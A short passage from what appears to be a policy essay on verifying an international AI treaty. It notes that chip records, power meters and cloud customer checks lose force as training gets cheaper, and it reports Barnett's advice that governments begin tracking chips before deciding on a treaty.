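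Some of these designs use several methods for the same task, but all four assume that a dangerous model needs many chips. Cheaper training would weaken the chip records, the power meters and the cloud providers' customer checks at the same time, and only interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work would keep much of their value. Barnett adds that nobody can say in advance when training will become too cheap or chips too scattered, and therefore advises governments to start tracking chips before they decide whether they want a treaty.
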